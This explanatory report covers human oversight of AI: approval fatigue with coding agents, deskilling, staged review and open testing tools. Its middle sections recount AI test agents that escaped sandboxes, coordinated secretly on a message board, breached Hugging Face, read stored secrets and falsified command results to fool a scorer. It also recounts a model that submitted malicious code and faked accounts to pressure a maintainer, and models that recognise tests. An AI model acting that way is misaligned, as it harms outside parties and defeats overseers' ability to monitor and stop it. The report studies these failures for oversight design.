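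The pay scheme may explain some of this. Participants earned more if the person they chose performed well, and in the researchers' checks the generic models were about 91 per cent accurate and the fair ones about 85 per cent. Participants therefore had a financial reason to follow the biased advice. But lenders and employers have the same reason, and in later interviews participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

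### Approving one request after another

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings or requests as they pile up, especially when nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on alert fatigue with 1,053 paid software testers. They used Anthropic's coding agent, which asked permission to run its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command shown in one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did no harm.

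Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore made testers less likely to refuse, but it cannot be the main explanation, because about five in six failed to refuse the command even when they were fresh. Some may not have recognised the danger. Others may not have cared much, because they were working in a test environment and none of their own projects were at risk.

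Anthropic also ran the commands through its "auto mode", which replaces permission requests with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent. People caught only six that it had let through, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6 per cent. Anthropic sells the product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default in August 2026. Developers protecting their own work might do better than the testers, but they would have to do much better to match the classifier.

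### Whether people lose the skill to take over

A bookkeeper who takes over when an AI agent fails has to know how to do the job herself. The best measurements of whether using AI weakens such skills come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI tools can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. Each of the 19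 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for known differences, but others may remain. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors inspected the bowel, which strongly affects how much a doctor finds.

A Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, in separate phases before, during and after the use of an AI tool. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

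| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse without the tool than they had before it was introduced. The result for experienced doctors is still compatible with a fall of up to 24 per cent in the odds of finding a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues had estimated a 31 per cent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma.

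Timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during the same months in which they used AI for other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Even a temporary loss would matter when an AI tool breaks down or someone has to switch it off, because the people who take over are still used to having it, as the Polish doctors were.

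### How people supervise coding agents at work

Programmers can choose how closely to supervise their coding agents, and most choose to review less of their work. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approved 97 per cent of permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of those who ran it from the command line had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a request, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off.

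People who write code with an agent and people who review its finished work both change their habits with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and long-standing users of Claude Code. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents submitted to public software projects in 2025. The researchers put the 11,429 reviews in chronological order for each person.

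| | With little experience | With more experience |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which users let Claude Code run without any approvals | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which users interrupted Claude Code | 5% | about 9% |
| Reviews that approved the agent's code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

A turn here is the work an agent does from the user's message until it next stops. Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee the agent but have switched from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

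The rise in interruptions supports this only weakly. People who approve every step have less need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise somewhat once they stopped doing so, however carefully they watched. Users also interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 per cent were made because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's data do not show whether users interrupted when the agent was about to do harm.

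The review data look more like declining care, but they could also reflect better code, since agents improved during 2025 and reviewers should approve better code more often. Yu and colleagues argue for habituation because comments fell as approvals rose, particularly among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. Better code would also need fewer comments, though. Their comparison with human programmers is better evidence about trust than about care. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone. To distinguish declining care from better code, researchers would need to know how many faults got past the reviewers, which Yu and colleagues did not measure.

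Anthropic used a model to re-examine sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and graded them for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. The figures cover only flagged sessions, and people who approve actions by hand may give the agent different work. Still, the figures are consistent with the tester experiment's finding that having a person approve every action protects less than it appears to.

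### When fewer approvals give better oversight

Asking a reviewer to approve fewer actions can improve oversight if the ones she still sees include enough of the harmful ones. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer catches 5 per cent of the harmful actions she sees when she has to approve everything, but 17 per cent when she gets only a few requests. These are roughly the late and early rates, respectively, in Anthropic's experiment. If she reviews all 200 actions, she catches 0.5 harmful actions a day on average (10 × 0.05). If software sends her only the 20 it rates riskiest, and eight of the harmful actions are among them, she catches about 1.4 (8 × 0.17).

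The software has to forward at least three of the ten harmful actions to the supervisor for her to do as well as before. If it forwards fewer, the company has less oversight as well as fewer approvals. Even with good ranking, she misses most of the harmful actions she sees, so the software should block the most dangerous ones itself. A user who only switches off approval requests gets none of these benefits, because no other check replaces them.

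Ranking software also makes mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Claude Code also returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so a person steps in when the agent seems stuck on something it should not do.

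### Interfaces that make intervention easier

Designers can also change what the supervisor sees and does. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and identified design patterns that give users more control. They argue for each pattern but did not test whether it improves decisions. The evidence on that comes from other studies and is uneven.

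The figures are most encouraging for visible plans. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. This suggests that people engage with plans, though they probably reject many because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger. Feng and colleagues warn that displaying a plan helps only if it matches what the agent does, and that too much detail overwhelms the reader. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals who saw how much each characteristic counted towards the AI's recommendation still followed biased advice.

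An easy way to interrupt is just as important once people stop approving each step. Herrmann recommends an interface that shows selected parts of the automated process, suggests possible interventions, and lets the user easily start, end and revise one. The bookkeeper might see only today's changes to suppliers' bank details, with a button beside each to hold payments until tomorrow. Usage records show that people do interrupt agents, but they contain no comparison of different stop buttons. Agents can also prompt an intervention by asking questions. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic acknowledges that it may not ask at the right moments.

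Some products let a user take over the agent's workspace, as when OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, hands the browser to its user. On sensitive sites such as banks, Operator's "watch mode" requires the user to supervise it directly. Feng and colleagues compare this with the rule that drivers of self-driving Teslas keep their hands on the wheel, which does not ensure that they watch the road. Taking over depends on the user's skill and on knowing where the agent left off, and the studies of radiologists and colonoscopists give reason to doubt that users will have either the skill or the knowledge.

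### Practising without the AI

A company can test whether its staff could cope without an agent by switching it off. Once a quarter, the bookkeepers might pay a day's invoices by hand while their manager records how long they take to reach normal speed, how many mistakes they make and who has never done it before. The manager could also plant forged invoices among the agent's requests, much as Anthropic planted its dangerous command, to learn how often the bookkeepers catch them. For the drill to be useful, staff need to know who may declare the agent off and when it can be switched back on.

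Where AI works well, people get worse results without it. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and in 36.7 per cent without it. Unaided practice on real patients could therefore mean missed growths, so much of it is better done on recorded or simulated cases. Neither colonoscopy study tested how much practice is needed to maintain a skill, so for now a hospital has to choose how often doctors practise and measure the results. Zhou's unit already tracks each doctor's detection rate, which would also reveal a gradual loss of skill, and works with doctors whose rates are low.

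Practice can also teach people how far to trust the system. Herrmann gives the example of a plant operator whose AI warns that a pump is about to fail. She has a spare ready, so a failure would do little harm, and she leaves the old pump running to see whether the prediction comes true. This teaches her something that repeatedly approving the AI's recommendations would not.

### Loosening review in stages

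Organisations can also start with close review and relax it as evidence accumulates. For example, a health service might let an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians would review the decisions afterwards, and after that they would check a weekly sample. The AI could choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which would limit the harm from a mistake.

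How much a sample reveals depends on its size. If a share p of decisions is wrong and a reviewer checks n of them, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an invented error rate of 1 per cent, the results are:

| Decisions checked | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

Suppose the AI treated 1,000 patients a week and gave 1 per cent of them a wrong prescription, while a physician checked 50 patients a week. The physician would need six weeks to check 300 patients and have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. By then, about 60 patients would have received a wrong prescription. As in the shutdown tests, a clean record is weak evidence, because an AI with a true error rate of about 3 per cent could still write 100 prescriptions without an error.

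The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half of them, she needs to check about 600 decisions instead of 300. Staged review could even make her less alert, since 100 good prescriptions in a row may build trust, as the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment did. Planted errors would show whether this was happening. To guard against it, reviewers could decide on a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

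### Whether a human overseer can make things worse

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that requiring an overseer can legitimise a flawed system. For example, a government agency might struggle to defend an unreliable algorithm that decides who receives benefits. If an official has to approve each decision, the agency can say the algorithm only gives advice. But if the official cannot detect the algorithm's errors, the same people still lose their benefits, and the agency can blame the official. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* uses Green's work to argue that checks on individual actions mostly produce compliance on paper, and that people should set the rules and leave routine checks to software.

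Others would keep human oversight but improve it. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), accepts that oversight by individuals is not enough to prevent discrimination. It proposes fairer models, guidelines on when to override the AI, training, continuous monitoring of results, and data that show decision-makers their own performance and possible biases. The experiment offers some support for improving the model as well as the oversight, since the fair models reduced gender bias. The Policy Lab has not yet shown that the other measures work.

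Neither position defends relying on human approval that nobody has tested, but they differ over what should happen in the meantime. Green's argument implies that an agency should not use an overseer to justify an algorithm until it can show that the overseer catches errors. Those who favour repair would keep the overseer in place while improving the conditions for oversight. European law presupposes this approach when it requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

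The invoice company could apply both views. If its bookkeeper catches only five of 100 planted forgeries, it should stop counting her approval as protection against fraud and add a check that works, such as a call to the supplier. But it should keep her authority to stop the agent, because when a supplier phones about a missing payment, she will have information that wasn't available to the agent or the fraud check.

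## What the incidents of 2026 show about stopping AI in time

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents ran in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May but did not begin stopping the tests until eight days after the break-in.

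The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards because testers learn little about a model's ability to attack software if it refuses to try.

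### Five chances to stop the tests

The timeline in OpenAI's technical report makes it possible to work out who knew something at each stage and what they did about it:

| Date | Who knew something | What they did | Days until OpenAI began stopping the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The news did not reach the leaders of the later response | 54 |
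| June 27 | On-call staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run | They advised that the run could continue | 22 |
| July 5 | Incident responders found that an intruder had administrator control of a shared server | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on July 7 | 14 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by unknown AI agents | It had shut the agents out but could not stop them | 3 |
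| July 19 | OpenAI's security staff received another alert | They began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | 0 |

The shared server supplied software packages to the sandboxes. Agents found they could leave notes for one another on it, and the first request for help appeared on May 12. The team that noticed this two weeks later had the best chance to prevent what followed. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs. It has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, so it may not have been clear whether the team had to report what it saw or was allowed to end the test.

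The on-call staff on June 27 knew more, having worked out that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route through the network. The technical report does not explain why they saw no need to stop the run. They may have mistaken a real warning for normal test behavior, since hacking tests produce odd network activity. Security Affairs, in *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, quotes sources interviewed by Reuters as saying that OpenAI also runs many tests at once, which makes it hard for staff to watch them closely.

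On July 5, after heavy agent traffic crashed the server, the responders treated the problem as a breach of that server. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to the server software's maker. OpenAI says the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although other staff had seen it in May and June. The repair therefore contained the incident but did not change the agents' behaviour, which had caused it. Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet, and by the following afternoon they had built a new message board.

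Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Senator Josh Hawley later called it reckless to continue testing after the behaviour had come to light. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight, but the responders evidently knew that the agents were causing the trouble, since the July repairs restricted what agents could do on the server. They restarted the tests without establishing why the agents had caused it.

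The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on Saturday, July 11. They gained high-level access to several of the company's server clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion, closed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials. It could not end the attack at its source because it didn't know whose agents these were. Guardrails on commercial AI models blocked its analysis of the attack records because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to use an open-weight model instead. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

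OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its own data. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool. OpenAI reported shutting down everything running on that family of models by July 23, then found one more copy on July 29.

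The technical report does not describe any agent resisting the shutdown. People took weeks to notice the problem and decide to act, hours to begin stopping the tests, and ten days to find the last copy of the model.

### The monitor that was not running

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out as it works) and flags misconduct. It covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

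A day would have been plenty of time to end a test. But the estimate may overstate the monitor's performance, because OpenAI refined its monitoring techniques with hindsight after the incident, and the next incident may look different. A page also helps only if somebody then stops the run, which did not happen after the alert on June 27.

OpenAI could have measured the models' full abilities with the monitor switched on, because reading an agent's reasoning does not change what the agent does. The other missing safeguards do change behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the harness and standing instructions of its commercial products. This could reduce their tendency to compromise systems outside the task more than 100-fold, compared with the sparse instructions OpenAI uses for research.

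About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A hundredfold reduction would leave seven, which could still be too many, because the agents shared their discoveries and hundreds copied a method that one had found. But seven agents might never have found one another. OpenAI's experiments don't show which is more likely.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board.

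Both accounts trace the trouble to tasks that may have no solution. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The accounts differ on what the agents were trying to get. OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. METR found that within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. It found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. OpenAI's account also gives this concern about the scorer as one reason the agents persisted.

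The difference matters for oversight because an agent whose goal is to fool a scorer can gain by falsifying its own records, while one whose goal is only to find an answer gains little by continuing once it has one. METR found false command results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all from small trials. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. These findings are hard to reconcile without the logs, but both are reasons to keep the records supervisors rely on where agents cannot write to them.

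The agents also had no good way to give up. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had found in their office simulations that models broke the rules most when the official procedure was blocked. OpenAI's training had made this worse by sometimes rewarding agents that got around broken tools. The company now rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It has not published the agents' instructions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders can't check whether the agents had permission to abandon a task.

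Some agents hesitated. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but it carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. Others refused to take part, but none of them alerted a human, as the Texas congressman Greg Casar notes in a letter to OpenAI (Casar, 2026). An agent that stops to ask for permission gives its operators a chance to intervene, provided that it asks a person and ignores answers from anyone else.

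METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. But OpenAI chose the period under study and could remove non-public information from the text. METR says it marked every removal that mattered to its conclusions. It did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or what it planned to change, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the missed warnings. The break-in is better supported, because Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated separately and found the same stolen credentials.

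### What OpenAI told Congress

In August, Casar and another House Democrat, Doris Matsui, asked OpenAI for details and logs of the incident. In a reply dated August 31 and public by September 2, the company said its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). OpenAI did not include the logs and referred the lawmakers to the reports already published.

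Casar called the answer insufficient. He wrote that six days of supervised access for investigators OpenAI had picked was not public release, and that the company had still not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission. A week later, Senator Blumenthal (2026) added that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 more posts, which suggested to him that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. METR had warned that its data missed a small fraction of the agents' communication.

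Publishing such logs in full would reveal working attack methods and other companies' secrets. But OpenAI had already shown unredacted transcripts to METR under an agreement, and it could give a government investigator the same access for the whole period from May to July. Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) criticises Anthropic too for withholding logs, and for not saying how often its internal models had acted outside their containers in the past year.

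### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, who may end the experiment. They are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also deciding which teams must respond and who may approve a restart, and it is working on a system that ends a test if nobody answers the page. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

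The rule now requires a test to pause unless somebody shows that it can continue. In June, the test kept running because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. On July 19, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But the responders would have needed to know which activity to pause, and they connected the alert with ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is therefore building tools that halt every test of a given type at once.

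It is less clear that the rule would have worked on June 27, when the staff on call correctly traced the activity but misjudged how serious it was. A time limit guards against indecision but not against confident mistakes. To guard against those too, the company has to define a false alarm as one where the activity did not happen, not one where a responder considers it harmless.

Severity levels agreed in advance would also help, and OpenAI is drawing some up. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, published a five-level scale for loss of control in February 2026. According to IST's *Q&A* (2026) on the scale, the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. At level 3, several warning signs may coincide, but people can intervene and correct course. At level 4, that ability starts to break down, and the system may be concealing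 what it does, causing real harm or working against its safety mechanisms.

The Hugging Face incident had features of both level 3 and level 4. The agents concealed their actions, did real damage and got around security controls, which are signs of level 4. Once people acted, they ended the tests, rebuilt the servers and replaced the credentials, as at level 3, but they could not recall the private data that agents had copied to public pages. A company that waits for proof of irreversibility before it escalates will often be too late, so the visible signs are probably a better trigger.

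A faster response also means more false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day, one of them is dangerous, and its monitor always catches that one. The burden then depends on how often the monitor flags harmless agents:

| Harmless agents flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Staff time at 30 minutes an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% | 5.5 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 50.5 hours |

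These figures are invented, but in general, when danger is rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. In the second row, the company would need six or seven people to check alarms full time, and alert fatigue would soon make them careless.

An automatic pause saves that half-hour, but it also interrupts every harmless agent that the monitor flags. In the first row, it is worthwhile if a dangerous agent would do more harm in 30 minutes than ten needless pauses would. In the second row, the agent would have to do more harm than a hundred needless pauses. The case for automation is strong for a test that can resume where it left off, because a needless pause does almost no harm and agents can take thousands of actions in half an hour. A person should probably decide whether to pause an agent that schedules a hospital's operations. Either way, the monitor and the switch have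 to be out of the agents' reach, which is a concern after agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's own security tool.

### The British test, and what one incident can prove

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on and the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's October 2026 paper, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports no resulting harm. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

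The testers had given this model a connection, so it could reach the public without breaking out of anything. A gate on outgoing messages and code would have required a person to approve them before they reached the maintainer.

The institute then replayed the scenario under different conditions. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they don't think they are being tested.

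Replays can show how often a failure happens, which an incident report alone cannot. One incident proves that a failure is possible, and a good timeline shows where the delay arose. METR has documented 44 cases of agents defying their users, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If those cases came from a thousand runs, the failure rate would be 4.4 per cent, but if they came from 44 million, it would be one in a million. The actual rate is unknown because nobody has counted the runs and incidents that went unnoticed cannot be counted.

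Comparisons between companies are just as uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models hacked real systems during tests, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. However, a company that searches its records thoroughly will find and report more cases than one that does not look.

Claims about what would have prevented an incident need the most caution, because nobody observed the alternative. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The researchers could then test whether a missing safeguard would have prevented the incident. OpenAI has run such tests, but so far only by itself.

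### When companies stop on purpose

AI companies also pause their own work, either as a precaution or in response to an incident. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* quotes a company blog post saying that OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while it ran smaller experiments. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI also paused because it had concluded that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

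The following month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a failed test can stop a release weeks before launch. But withholding a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the model that led the attack was never meant for release. It protects the public from customers' use of a model, but the danger from tests and internal work remains until the company controls those too.

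A company that halts its own work also decides when to resume. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI in October to keep its pause in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Other members of Congress have introduced bills that would let the government order shutdowns.

Anthropic announced the longest of these delays on November 30. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Its smaller-scale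 research continues.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One plausible reason is that research continues during the delay, so its results will be ready when training starts. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not from observation, and it covers only when dangerous capabilities appear. The delay could be far more useful than the estimate suggests if Anthropic spends it finding its own unmonitored tests.

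## Open tools for inspecting and testing AI systems

Most of what outsiders know about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face comes from records that OpenAI chose to share. With a released model, outsiders can also run tests of their own. Governments, companies and nonprofits publish free tools for this, and several organisations keep public databases of past incidents:

| Tool | What it examines | What it makes visible |
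|---|---|---|
| Inspect | A model or agent doing a prepared test | How often it succeeds or misbehaves |
| Petri | A model in situations that another AI model simulates | Misconduct that nobody wrote a fixed test for |
| Inspect Scout | Records of tests or of real use | Why an agent succeeded or failed |
| Incident databases | Public reports of harm | What has already gone wrong elsewhere |

### Writing and running a test in Inspect

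The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is open-source software, which anyone can use, read and change. The institute develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for testing AI. A test in Inspect has three parts:

- The **dataset** is a list of samples, each with an input for the model and usually a target, meaning the right answer.
- The **solver** produces an answer to each sample. It can be a single call to a model or an agent that uses tools over many turns.
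- The **scorer** grades the answers.

Suppose the invoice company wants to know whether its agent would pay a forged invoice. An engineer writes 100 emailed invoices, half of them forged, and marks each one PAY or HOLD. The core of the test is then only a few lines of code:

```python
@task
def forged_invoices():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("invoices.json"),
        solver=react(
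            prompt="Process the invoice, then answer PAY or HOLD.",
            tools=[bash()],
        ),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=30,
    )
```

Here `react()` is a ready-made agent loop that runs until the agent submits an answer. The agent's tool, `bash()`, runs commands in a sandbox, and the message limit ends runs that go on too long without an answer. The engineer starts the test with `inspect eval forged_invoices.py --model` followed by a model's name, and can change the name to test another model. Inspect saves a log of each run, which she can read in a viewer.

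The scorer is the weak part of this test because `includes()` only checks whether the right word appears in the agent's answer. An agent that answered "HOLD, do not PAY" every time would pass every sample, and an agent could also pay the forger first and then answer HOLD. The engineer can fix both problems by writing a scorer that reads the payment file in the sandbox instead of the agent's answer. Inspect can also have a model grade free-text answers, but the model being tested grades its own answers unless the engineer names another grader.

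She could test a stop command similarly, by sending one partway through the task and scoring whether any tool call follows. The scorer should check for more than refusals, because many of the failures Biyani and colleagues found were silent.

### How a second group repeats the test

To share the test, the engineer puts the code in a public repository and lists it with Inspect Evals, a collection maintained by the London nonprofit Generality Labs. Each new listing must include a 40-character identifier for the exact version of the code. Software checks that this version exists, and an AI model checks whether the code matches its description and whether it would do anything malicious, such as steal passwords. A second group then downloads and installs that version and runs the same command.

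The second group also needs the same version of the model, the same grader and the same limits. The UK institute has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing use changes its measured ability. Even with identical settings, two groups may struggle to compare results because different test frameworks save them in incompatible formats. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format that includes the settings needed to judge whether two scores are comparable.

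Until May 2026, contributors added their code to one shared package after a long review. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that this became unsustainable once the package held more than 120 evaluations with over 200 tasks. Under the new system, a change to one test can't break another, but most quality checks no longer block a listing, so a listing doesn't prove that a test measures what it is supposed to. Users who find a fault can upload logs that demonstrate it, according to the package page for *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

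In *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the UK institute reported in June 2026 that more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. Apollo Research dropped its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". These examples show that professional testers find Inspect useful, but not how often their tests have changed a developer's decision.

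### Using one model to audit another

Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, searches more widely than a fixed test, which can reveal only the problems its author thought of. A person writes a short "seed" instruction that describes a situation, such as a conflict between a professional duty and an ethical concern. An auditor model invents the details, plays the user and simulates the tools, while the model being tested responds. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception.

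For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic tested recent models on 181 seeds. Two auditors ran every seed once, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored each transcript. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It took actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. The audit shows that outsiders can find such a pattern without help from the developer, xAI. Determining whether xAI had missed the pattern would require a comparison with its own findings.

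Anthropic was also comparing its own models with its competitors'. In May 2026 it transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it did this to make Petri independent of any AI lab. By then, Petri was a major part of the UK institute's tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

Many models recognise Petri's simulations as tests. Anthropic rewrote the seeds to be more realistic and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, the changes reduced how often Claude models said they were in a test, with a median relative reduction of 47.3 per cent. This measure misses models that recognise the test without saying so. Some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the changes. Anthropic suspects that they overlooked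 opportunities for misconduct that were now less obvious, so their better scores may not reflect better behaviour.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work from. This raised their measure of how well the transcripts pass for real use from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. An add-on called Dish goes further by running the target inside the real product's software, with that product's instructions and tools.

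### Whether automated auditors give consistent results

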